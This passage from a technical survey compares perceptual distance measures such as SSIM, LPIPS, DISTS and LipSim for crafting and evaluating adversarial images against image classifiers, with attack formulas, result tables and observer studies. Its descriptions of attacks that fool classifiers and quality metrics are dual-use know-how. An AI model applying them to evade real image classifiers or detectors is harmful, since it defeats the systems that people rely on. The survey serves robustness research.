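4. Multiply each channel's difference by a weight, then square and add up the results.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

In symbols,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

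where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer l, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the normalised lists, $w_l$ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with outputs (3, 4) at some position in the original and (4, 3) in the altered image. Dividing each by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. With both weights equal to 1, this position contributes 0.08. If the second weight is 0.5, it contributes 0.05. If the altered image's outputs were (6, 8), the position would contribute nothing, because dividing by length keeps only the proportions between channels.

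The VGG network has millions of parameters, but only 1,472 weights are fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgements, in each of which a person chose which of two distorted versions of a 64 × 64 pixel patch was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, compression and flaws introduced by neural networks that process images. A small additional network predicts the person's choice from the two distances, and training adjusts the weights to make those predictions more accurate. Some judgements, including all those on the outputs of real image-processing software, were used only for testing.

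People do not always agree, so Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit. If four out of five people chose the first version, a measure that also chose it scored 80% for that comparison. Guessing would average 50%. The table shows the average over six test sets, and the deep features in it had not yet been fitted to human choices.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| ℓ2 | 63.2% |
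| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

AlexNet's features score about halfway between SSIM and a human judge. A measure can score higher than a person, because a person sometimes sides with the minority. When the vote is four to one, a person can expect to score 68%, while a measure that always predicts the majority scores 80%.

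SSIM did no better than plain ℓ2 in this test. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions, which are common in the dataset. Adversarial perturbations mostly leave objects where they are, so this test may understate SSIM's value to an attacker. The measures also differ on blur, which deep features penalise more, and on regularly patterned noise, which they tend to penalise less.

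Fitting the weights adds little. On the outputs of real image-processing software, it raised agreement with human judgements by 1.1 points for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. Adjusting the whole network to fit the human judgements improved its predictions for the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but made them worse for the real software. Most of what LPIPS has learned about similarity therefore comes from training to classify photographs. The structure of the network is not enough on its own, since a network with random parameters did not do much better than the old formulas.

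Zhang and colleagues found that features that were better for classification also tended to match human judgements better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that features from better classifiers can match human judgements less well. It also questions whether a perceptual measure needs deep features, and proposes one based on linear prediction.

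The training task also matters for an attacker. The weights were learned from people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked worse. The distortions were mostly visible, since people noticed them 72% of the time in a separate test with patches from the same collection. The training task did not test whether anyone would notice a faint change, and the distortions included no adversarial perturbations.

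*Image Quality Assessment* (2020) introduced DISTS, which combines the two approaches by making SSIM-like comparisons between deep features. According to *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021), the designers of DISTS fitted its weights to match human ratings and to tolerate replacing one sample of a texture with another, such as a different patch of the same grass.

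### SSIM and LPIPS in the same attack

Agreement with people on distorted patches does not settle which distance makes a better attack. Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, come close to a controlled test, because their attack works with either. They minimise

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class k and y is the original label. The first part reaches zero when the label changes, and λ sets the price of distortion. The distance d can be 1 − SSIM or LPIPS, both of which are lower for more similar images.

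The attacker can see the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The attack keeps a set of probabilities for each pixel, which in the main version cover three options: darken it by about 13 levels, leave it alone, or brighten it by the same amount. In every round, the attack draws new noise for 1% of the pixels and queries the classifier. If the loss falls below the best so far, the attack raises the probability of that noise; otherwise, it lowers that probability. The attack also treats the distance as a black box, so it doesn't need the gradient of SSIM or LPIPS and can use either one without other changes.

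Li and Chen ran both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two rows show results with λ adjusted for each image to minimise distortion. The colour column uses CIEDE2000, which neither version optimises.

| Distance in the loss | λ | Success | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Colour difference | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.941 | 356 |
| 1 − SSIM | 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.741 | 401 |
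| LPIPS | 10 | 100% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.762 | 450 |
| 1 − SSIM | 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.703 | 1,395 |
| LPIPS | 100 | 98.1% | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.711 | 1,174 |
| 1 − SSIM | 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.622 | 2,534 |
| LPIPS | 200 | 95.1% | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.635 | 1,928 |
| 1 − SSIM | Adjusted | 100% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.204 | 7,678 |
| LPIPS | Adjusted | 100% | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.277 | 6,694 |

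At λ = 100 and λ = 200, the SSIM version scores better than the LPIPS version even on LPIPS, so Li and Chen chose SSIM for the rest of their experiments. But the same λ does not penalize distortion equally in the two versions. The SSIM version also used more queries and failed more often at these settings, so it was probably trading more queries and failures for its lower distortion.

A fairer comparison matches the number of queries. At λ = 100, the SSIM version uses 1,395 queries, which is between the counts for the LPIPS version's two settings. Interpolating between those settings gives the LPIPS version scores of roughly 0.046 for 1 − SSIM, 0.050 for LPIPS and 0.69 for colour difference, compared with 0.036, 0.051 and 0.70 for the SSIM version. Optimising SSIM therefore gives a clearly better SSIM score and about the same scores on the other two measures. With λ adjusted for each image,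 each version does better on the measure it optimises, and the SSIM version has the lower colour difference but uses 15% more queries.

The learned distance therefore shows no advantage in this attack, and it takes more computation because every query needs another pass through a deep network. The lack of advantage may be due to the attack, which changes all three colour channels of a pixel by the same amount and in only three sizes, so it cannot make the subtle changes that might score better under LPIPS. In Li and Chen's study, ten people judged images from the SSIM version less distorted than those from other black-box attacks 82.1% of the time, but they did not compare them with images from the LPIPS version.

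Adding a distance to the loss helps only if the attack can act on it. On one classifier, adding 1 − SSIM to the loss lowered the distortion of the AutoZOOM attack from 0.038 to 0.028. For Square Attack, which changes whole squares of pixels at once, distortion fell only from 0.280 to 0.260, and for SignHunter it rose from 0.157 to 0.220.

The second comparison is more recent. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, most of which limit or minimise an ℓp norm. At each of several stages, DASH runs every attack on the current image and takes a weighted average of the results. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

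$$1.3\, f_y(x') + \big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')\big)$$

where $f_y$ is now the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They also tried LPIPS in place of 1 − SSIM. The table shows both versions against a classifier trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The success rate is an average over the classifier alone and with four methods of cleaning up the image first.

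| Distance in the loss | Success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − SSIM | 99.77% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |
| LPIPS | 99.84% | 0.923 | 0.0155 |

Nafi and colleagues fairly describe the results as similar, though the SSIM version is slightly better on both distances. Surprisingly, optimising LPIPS gave a worse LPIPS score than optimising SSIM. This may be because the two terms have different scales. At these scores, 1 − SSIM contributes 0.056 to the loss, while LPIPS contributes about 0.016 if its weight was also 1, so the LPIPS version penalised distortion less.

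DASH is also a weak test of the distances because it can only mix existing attacks. It has three stages with eleven options at each (the ten attacks, or doing nothing), so it learns only 33 numbers, none of which controls an individual pixel. Much of the visual quality comes from the attacks it mixes. C&W alone, which minimises ℓ2 and uses no perceptual measure, scored 0.944 on SSIM and 0.0153 on LPIPS against the same classifier. It fooled that classifier every time, but far less often after clean-up.

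### Every image within an LPIPS distance

Nafi and colleagues note that an attacker can't simply clip an image to a given SSIM or LPIPS limit, which is partly why they use a penalty. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi nevertheless define a threat model by an LPIPS limit in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that a defence would ideally cover every altered image that people cannot tell from the original. Nobody can compute that set, so they instead use all images within a given LPIPS distance ε of the original, and call this the neural perceptual threat model.

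Their LPIPS omits the fitted weights, so it uses no human judgements. It is the square root of the formula above with every weight set to 1, so a limit of 0.5 in their results corresponds to 0.25 in that formula. The features can come from a separate network, usually AlexNet, or from the classifier under attack.

Their first attack, PPGD, alternates between a step that raises the classifier's loss and a projection back inside the limit. For an ordinary ℓ2 limit, the best small step simply follows the gradient g. For LPIPS, the attack must consider how each pixel affects each feature. If the matrix J holds those effects, the best step is proportional to

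$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g$$

This generalises Luo and colleagues' rule, which divides the gradient at each pixel by that pixel's sensitivity. If no two pixels affected the same feature, the formula above would divide each gradient by the square of the pixel's sensitivity. The off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ describe how changes to different pixels combine, which a map with one value per pixel cannot express.

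Using that extra information directly would take a lot of computation. For a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, $J^\top J$ would have about 23 billion entries, so Laidlaw and colleagues never write it out. They approximate the step with five rounds of a standard method that only needs to multiply the matrix by a vector.

Their second attack, LPA, turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

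The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round ends with the image outside the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside at the end, LPA projects it back in. At the test settings, LPA takes about 600 forward passes through the networks and 400 backward passes, which compute gradients.

### Approximate and exact projection

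Both attacks may need to project the altered image onto the nearest image within the LPIPS limit, and they can only approximate this projection. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods. Bisection searches the straight line between the altered image and the original for the point where LPIPS reaches the limit, halving the interval at each step. This weakens every part of the perturbation equally, including changes that barely affect LPIPS. The other, based on Newton's method, moves the image in the direction that lowers LPIPS fastest and usually brings it within the limit in two or three steps.

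The choice greatly affects the results. The table shows the same classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Source of the features | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |

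Switching PPGD from bisection to Newton's method lowers the classifier's measured accuracy by 16.5 points when the distance uses AlexNet's features, but raises it when the distance uses the classifier's own features. This may be because the classifier's features determine both the distance and the label, so the quickest way to reduce the distance may also undo the attack.

The fixed σ-map limits each pixel separately, so σ-PGD's projection is exact, and if the attack fails, only its search can be the cause. With an LPIPS limit, the projection may also be the cause. A defender who tested only PPGD with bisection would have reported 45.2% accuracy for a classifier whose accuracy LPA reduces to 2.4%.

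### Training against the LPIPS limit

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, uses the same limit to train a more robust classifier:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging image within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to label it correctly. Running LPA on every training image would take too long, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single run of ten steps and skips the final projection. To protect accuracy on unaltered photographs, they only attack images the classifier already labels correctly.

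Without the projection, some training images lie outside the limit, which affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with a limit of 0.5 and no projection withstood four attacks on 21.9% of images. Adding the projection reduced this to 5.8%, close to the 4.9% from training with a limit of 0.4 and no projection. The nominal limit therefore understates how strong the unprojected training attacks were.

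The main test uses five attacks that played no part in PAT: the two norm attacks, one that alters the data in a compressed JPEG image, one that shifts pixels slightly (StAdv), and one that changes colours across the whole picture (ReColorAdv). The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100. The last column counts an image only if the classifier withstood all five attacks.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
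|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ limit | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 limit | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

A classifier trained by PAT with its own features withstands all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for one trained with an ℓ2 limit. Almost all of the gain comes from the attacks that shift pixels or alter colours, where norms are least informative. The AlexNet version is perhaps more impressive, because it does not lower ordinary accuracy. It matches or beats ℓ2 training in every column except JPEG, where it is 0.7 points behind.

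Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the sizes of the five kinds of perturbation. The perturbations' ℓp norms differ enormously, so a norm limit large enough to include all five would be far too loose for some. Their LPIPS distances are much more similar, so one limit can cover them all. This supports using a perceptual distance, but not specifically a learned one. The researchers did not repeat the training with an SSIM limit, which would have tested whether the deep features were necessary.

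The test attacks were also "unseen" in only a limited sense, since they were new in kind but not much larger than the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, their average distance was 1.13 by AlexNet's features, against a training limit of 1, and 0.88 by the classifier's own features, against a limit of 0.5. The AlexNet version, whose limit was exceeded by less, did better. It withstood all four attacks in that test on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.9% for the other version. But its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 71.6% compared with 82.4%.

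A defender who knows which attacks to expect can train on them directly. Training against whichever of the four CIFAR-10 attacks did the most damage gave 21.4% accuracy against all four together, about the same as PAT with its own features. Ordinary accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.0%, but training took four times as long and protected less well against attacks within the LPIPS limit.

Neither kind of training gives a classifier much protection against an attacker who searches all the images within the LPIPS limit. On ImageNet-100, LPA, an attack of this kind, reduced the better PAT classifier to 2.4% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained classifier to 0.5%. PAT does make a classifier more resistant to several weaker attacks whose images fall roughly within that limit.

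## Attacks on the distance measures themselves

Researchers usually test SSIM and LPIPS on distortions such as noise, blur and compression, which nobody designed to score well. An attack that optimises one of these measures searches a large number of altered images for one that fools the classifier and scores well. An image can score well because the change is hard to see or because the measure underestimates how visible it is, and the search does not distinguish between the two. A good score after optimisation is therefore weaker evidence that a change is hard to see than the same score on an ordinary distortion.

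### A measure that ignores one direction

Take a greyscale image of 1,000 pixels and suppose, for the sake of the example, that ℓ2 matches human vision perfectly. A faulty measure removes any checkerboard pattern from the perturbation δ before taking its length:

$$D(\delta) = \|\delta - (u \cdot \delta)\,u\|_2$$

The vector u is a checkerboard whose pixels alternate between +1/√1000 and −1/√1000. On average, random noise spreads its squared length evenly over 1,000 independent directions, so only a thousandth of it lies along u. This makes D about 0.05% too low for random noise, so no test on noisy images would reveal the fault.

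An attack that minimises D would quickly find the checkerboard direction. Suppose that following the classifier's gradient changes the label at an ℓ2 length of 10, or about 0.3 levels per pixel. For a typical gradient, the checkerboard direction gives about 3% as much progress per unit of length, so the attack has to go 32 times as far and change every pixel by 10 levels. The attack would still use the checkerboard, because doing so lowers D from 10 to 0.

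Real measures can be insensitive to many more directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022), consider models that reduce an image to one quality score. At any given image, a small step in any direction at right angles to the score's gradient leaves the score almost unchanged.

A measure can also give a high distance to a change that nobody can see. Such a change could hide a copy of a protected picture from software that looks for copies. For an adversarial attack that minimises the distance, the danger is instead a visible change with a low distance. Most published attacks on measures produce invisible changes with high distances, so they are only indirect evidence about this danger.

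### Reversing a ranking

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, reused data collected for LPIPS, in which people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. They kept the 12,227 pairs on which everyone agreed, then altered the closer patch until the measure ranked it as the farther one. If the alteration is invisible, people would still choose the same patch, so the measure's reversed ranking is an error. Ghildyal and Liu judged for themselves whether the alterations were invisible.

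One of their attacks, PGD, takes up to 30 small gradient steps and changes no value by more than about 4 levels. Another changes a single pixel and needs only the measure's output. The table includes reversals only for cases that the measure originally ranked correctly. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are learned measures, like LPIPS.

| Measure | Correct before attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
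|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agrees with people most often, but PGD reverses its rankings more than three times as often as those of ℓ2. Ghildyal and Liu (ICLR 2024) concluded that more accurate learned measures may not be more robust than traditional ones. But DISTS is nearly as accurate as LPIPS and resists PGD best of all, so greater accuracy doesn't have to mean less robustness.

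PGD can reverse a measure's ranking even when the measure has no blind spot. It reversed 24% of the rankings by the ℓ2 norm, which counts every direction equally, only because the two patches were nearly tied. The reversal rate depends heavily on how far apart the images are. On 256 × 256 pixel photographs from a compression contest, PGD reversed at least 99% of the correct rankings for ℓ2, SSIM and LPIPS. The stronger evidence against LPIPS comes from another set, where people's preferences were clearer and PGD reversed 6% for ℓ2, 37% for SSIM and 73% for LPIPS.

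Ghildyal and Liu also tested the reverse attack, which is the relevant direction for adversarial examples. They altered the worse patch until LPIPS with AlexNet ranked it as the closer one, and succeeded in 60% of the cases that LPIPS had ranked correctly. The root-mean-square change averaged 1.3 levels, so a faint extra perturbation was enough to lower the LPIPS distance of a visibly distorted patch.

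To see whether such errors carry over to other measures, they made 2,726 altered patches against LPIPS with AlexNet, using stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly. stAdv alone reversed only 4% of the correct rankings for ℓ2 and SSIM, and 6% for DISTS and for LPIPS with VGG, but it reversed 31% for PIM, a learned measure that had been robust to small shifts in other tests. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised the figures to 12% for ℓ2, 26% for SSIM, 33% for DISTS and, highest of all, 43% for LPIPS with VGG, another version of the attacked measure.

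### An attack with people in the loop

Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted to be sure that people could not see their perturbations. They attacked no-reference quality models, which rate a single image without seeing the original. BRISQUE uses hand-crafted statistics, CORNIA learns a collection of typical image patches, and Ma19 and UNIQUE are deep networks. The attack maximises

$$-D(x, x_0) + \lambda\,\big(f(x) - f(x_0)\big)^2$$

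where $x_0$ is the starting image, f(x) is the predicted quality and $f(x_0)$ is the average human rating of the starting image. For D they tried ℓ∞, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS.

They did not trust any of these distances to guarantee that a change is invisible, because two images at the same distance from an original can differ drastically in quality. They also distrusted JND models, which researchers have tested only on simple changes such as noise and compression, and which may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

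The researchers instead asked people whether the changes were visible. For each of 12 photographs and each pairing of a quality model with a distance, they generated 32 images with different values of λ, for a total of 6,144. Fifteen observers saw each altered image and its starting image for one second each and reported whether the two looked different. An altered image counted as below the visible threshold if observers failed to tell it apart 75% of the time. Among the images below the threshold in each group of 32, the researchers kept the one with the largest change in predicted quality, which gave 192 counterexamples.

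Before the attack, the rank correlation between predicted quality and human ratings was at least 0.90 for every model. With the counterexamples included, it fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. The hand-crafted BRISQUE did no better, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.20. Twelve photographs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

The counterexamples mostly failed against other models. When a model rated images made to fool a different one, the correlation stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. The perturbations for BRISQUE appeared mainly in smooth and textured regions, where its statistics are easiest to manipulate, while those for CORNIA followed edges and strong textures.

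Zhang, Li and colleagues also removed the distance term and maximised only predicted quality. All four models then gave higher scores to photographs with obvious, annoying distortions, the same failure as in the toy checkerboard example.

### Training a measure to resist attack

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) apply adversarial training to LPIPS itself:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(g_\theta(d_w(x, x_0 + \delta),\, d_w(x, x_1)),\, h\big)$$

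Here x is the original patch, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are its two distorted versions, and h is the human preference. The inner step perturbs one patch to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The outer step adjusts the LPIPS weights w and the small network $g_\theta$ that predicts the preference. The paper describes the deep features as adversarially trained, but in this formula the features stay fixed and only their weights change.

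With R-LPIPS, average agreement with people over six kinds of distortion falls only slightly, from 69.8% to 69.2%, and most of the loss is on traditional distortions such as noise and blur. When an attack changes one patch by up to 8 levels, agreement rises modestly, from 59.9% to 62.4%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to attack classifiers that had been through perceptual adversarial training (PAT). On CIFAR-10, a PAT classifier correctly classified 9.8% of images under LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. But their histograms show that R-LPIPS gives much lower values than LPIPS to the same perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes under R-LPIPS, which may explain why that attack was stronger.

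LipSim, from Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), offers a proof. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves farther than its input, and every output has length 1. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two outputs, so

$$|d(x_1 + \delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| = |\langle f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1),\, f(x_2)\rangle| \le \|f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

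The distance therefore cannot change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. For a choice between two images $x_0$ and $x_1$, the ranking is safe from any perturbation of the reference image smaller than

$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.1, and the outputs for $x_0$ and $x_1$ are 0.5 apart, R is 0.4. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, shifts each value by only about a quarter of a level.

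In exchange for this guarantee, LipSim agrees with people less often than DreamSim, the distance it imitates. DreamSim combines three large image networks and is fitted to human choices in a dataset called NIGHTS. It agrees with those choices 96.2% of the time, and LipSim 85.6%. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 1, DreamSim's agreement falls to 16.7% and LipSim's to 79.8%. Proven agreement is lower. For a version of LipSim with 82.9% agreement, it is 66.4% at an ℓ2 size of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42.

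The proof also concerns the less relevant mistake, since it limits how high the distance can go for a small change but doesn't prevent a low distance for a large one. A network that gave the same output for every image would satisfy the bound and score every distortion as zero. The bound helps catch a visible distortion only if LipSim already gives it a high distance, in which case a small extra perturbation cannot hide it.

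### More robust measures in 2025 and 2026

Making the underlying network robust before using it as a measure gave better results. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues started with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and used adversarial training on ImageNet to make its image features more stable. They then compared it with older measures by changing each pixel value in the reference image by up to 4 levels.

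| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Robust CLIP matches human judgments more often than ordinary CLIP, so robustness did not reduce agreement here. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that carry little meaning and leaves those that people also use. R-LPIPS did far worse than in its original evaluation, although this attack was half the size. This attack ran for 100 steps and changed the reference instead of a distorted patch, so the tests are not identical.

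The best results are on NIGHTS, which is less useful than BAPPS for adversarial examples because it covers which of two synthetic images better preserves things like pose, object shape and the number of items. BAPPS is closer to measuring visible distortion, but even the best measure in the table is wrong on it about 70% of the time under attack.

In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) test the more relevant mistake, in which an attack makes a distorted image score better than it should. BiRQA feeds a small network four hand-crafted maps of SSIM, local variance, colour differences and local texture patterns. Its training compares each attacked image with unaltered "anchor" images of slightly higher and slightly lower quality, and the loss penalises any score outside the range of the anchors' scores. This avoids guessing how much the attack has lowered the image's true quality,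 but it assumes that the perturbation is at most slightly visible.

The table gives rank correlations with human ratings. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks, here with changes of up to 8 levels.

| Measure | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS with anchored training | 0.860 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA with anchored training | 0.941 | 0.597 |

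Anchored training lowers correlation by 0.013 to 0.033 on unattacked images and raises it by 0.25 to 0.29 under attack. Before that training, the hand-crafted inputs give BiRQA only a small advantage over LPIPS.

Gushchin and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If the anchors' scores are within 0.1 of their human ratings on a ten-point scale, each attacked image has anchors rated within 0.25 of its own rating, and no attacked image's score falls outside the range of its anchors' scores by more than 0.1, then no score is off by more than 0.45. Because the last condition must hold for the attacked images themselves, this proof, unlike LipSim's, does not guarantee anything about attacks that training did not cover.

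### Fixed formulas

SSIM has a gradient that an attack can exploit, as with LPIPS. Its failures are easier to predict than those of LPIPS because they follow from its formula. For example, if software computes SSIM on brightness alone, an attacker could turn a whole region from mid-grey (128, 128, 128) to pink (187, 98, 128) and keep an SSIM of 1.

The penalty for noise also levels off. In a flat window, ten times the noise that halves the score reduces it almost to zero, so the first small amount lowers the score about as much as all the noise added after it. An attack that minimises 1 − SSIM can therefore reduce the total penalty by concentrating heavy noise in a few windows and leaving the rest unchanged, although those few windows may be what people notice.

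A map of local variation is harder to manipulate because it stays fixed during the attack, but changes within its limits can still combine into a conspicuous pattern. If the σ-map permits changes of 20 levels throughout a patch of foliage, an attacker could brighten a region shaped like a letter. The objective of an ordinary attack doesn't favour letters, but the attack may well produce other visible patterns, such as the opposite changes σ-PGD makes to neighbouring pixels.

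The ℓ2 norm is hard to exploit in this way because no large perturbation has a small ℓ2 norm, but it is a poor guide to what people see. A measure that an attack minimises must both resist optimisation and agree with people's judgements, and having one of these properties does not guarantee the other.

### Scoring with a measure the attack did not optimise

Researchers should score an attack with a measure that it did not optimise. Li and Chen did this when they also compared the SSIM and LPIPS versions of their attack by colour difference. Luo and colleagues instead ranked attacks by the distance their own attack used.

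The held-out measure should also be of a different kind from the one the attack optimises. Errors made for LPIPS with AlexNet carried over to LPIPS with VGG far more often than to ℓ2, so scoring an LPIPS attack with another version of LPIPS is a weak check. The held-out measure also has to play no part in choosing settings, because a researcher who tries a hundred settings and publishes the one with the best SSIM has optimised SSIM.

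Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, follow the rule fairly closely. They modify an existing attack by adding a penalty on the largest single change, then score the results with nine other measures, including LPIPS, DISTS and NIQE, which estimates how natural an image looks without using the original. With changes of up to 16 levels, LPIPS improved by 17% and NIQE by 14% on average, and the attacks succeeded at least as often. They also vary the size of the perturbation and compare attacks at equal success rates, since a weaker attack would otherwise seem better hidden. Several of the nine measures compare deep features and may share the same errors, so their results are not independent.

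A held-out score still measures distortion, not visibility. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, limits the largest change and reports LPIPS and SSIM afterwards. With changes of up to 8 levels, the averages are 0.09 for LPIPS and 0.85 for SSIM. *RAID* presents these as the lowest measured distortion in the collection but does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

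## What human observers notice, and how attacks are reported

Whether a distance measure predicts what people notice depends on the task they are given. Observers who can compare an altered photograph with the original may notice a slight colour shift that would look natural on its own. If they see only the altered photograph, they have to judge whether anything looks wrong. Observer studies of adversarial images have used both tasks, and a measure can do well on one and badly on the other.

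### Comparing an image with its original

In 2019, Fezza and colleagues published *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, which introduced a database of adversarial images rated by human observers. They used it to test fifteen measures that might replace the ℓp norms. They argued that these norms do not match human judgement, as Sharif and colleagues and Sen and colleagues also found.

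Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi ran an observer study to check their use of LPIPS as a threat model. People viewed pairs of images, produced by several kinds of attack, and reported whether the two looked different. LPIPS distances correlated well with how often people reported a difference. This is good evidence for LPIPS when perturbations are fairly small and people can see the original, because they are then making the same comparison as LPIPS.

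### Judging an image without its original

In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues argue that earlier observer studies were too loosely designed to support firm conclusions. Most omitted at least one basic precaution, such as checking that participants were paying attention or calculating in advance how many were needed. SCOOTER is a standard procedure that includes these precautions. The researchers first used it on six "unrestricted" attacks, which have no ℓp limit on how much the pixels can change. Some recolour the photograph, while others alter it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

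Participants work online. They must pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 50 unaltered and 50 attacked photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images test their attention. The software draws the photographs at random, so a participant might never see both versions of the same photograph. A session takes about 18 minutes, and testing one attack costs about £215, including pay for people who fail the checks.

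To pass, an attack has to show that

$$|\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{attacked}}| \le 0.2$$

where the two terms are the average ratings of unaltered and attacked photographs. An ordinary significance test would be too easy to pass, because a study with very few participants might find no significant difference even if one existed. SCOOTER instead uses an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is larger than 0.2 until the data show otherwise. The researchers based the margin on how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied between simulated groups of participants. It therefore reflects how steady the ratings are and is not a threshold of visibility.

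The first six studies had 346 participants in total, and a seventh, which tested the GA-DMI-FSA attack, had another 50. The table gives the fooling rate against a classifier trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Attack | What it alters | Fooling rate | Attacked | Unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DMI-FSA | A learned representation of the image | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
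| AdvPP | The image, with a diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | The image, with a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | The image, with a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
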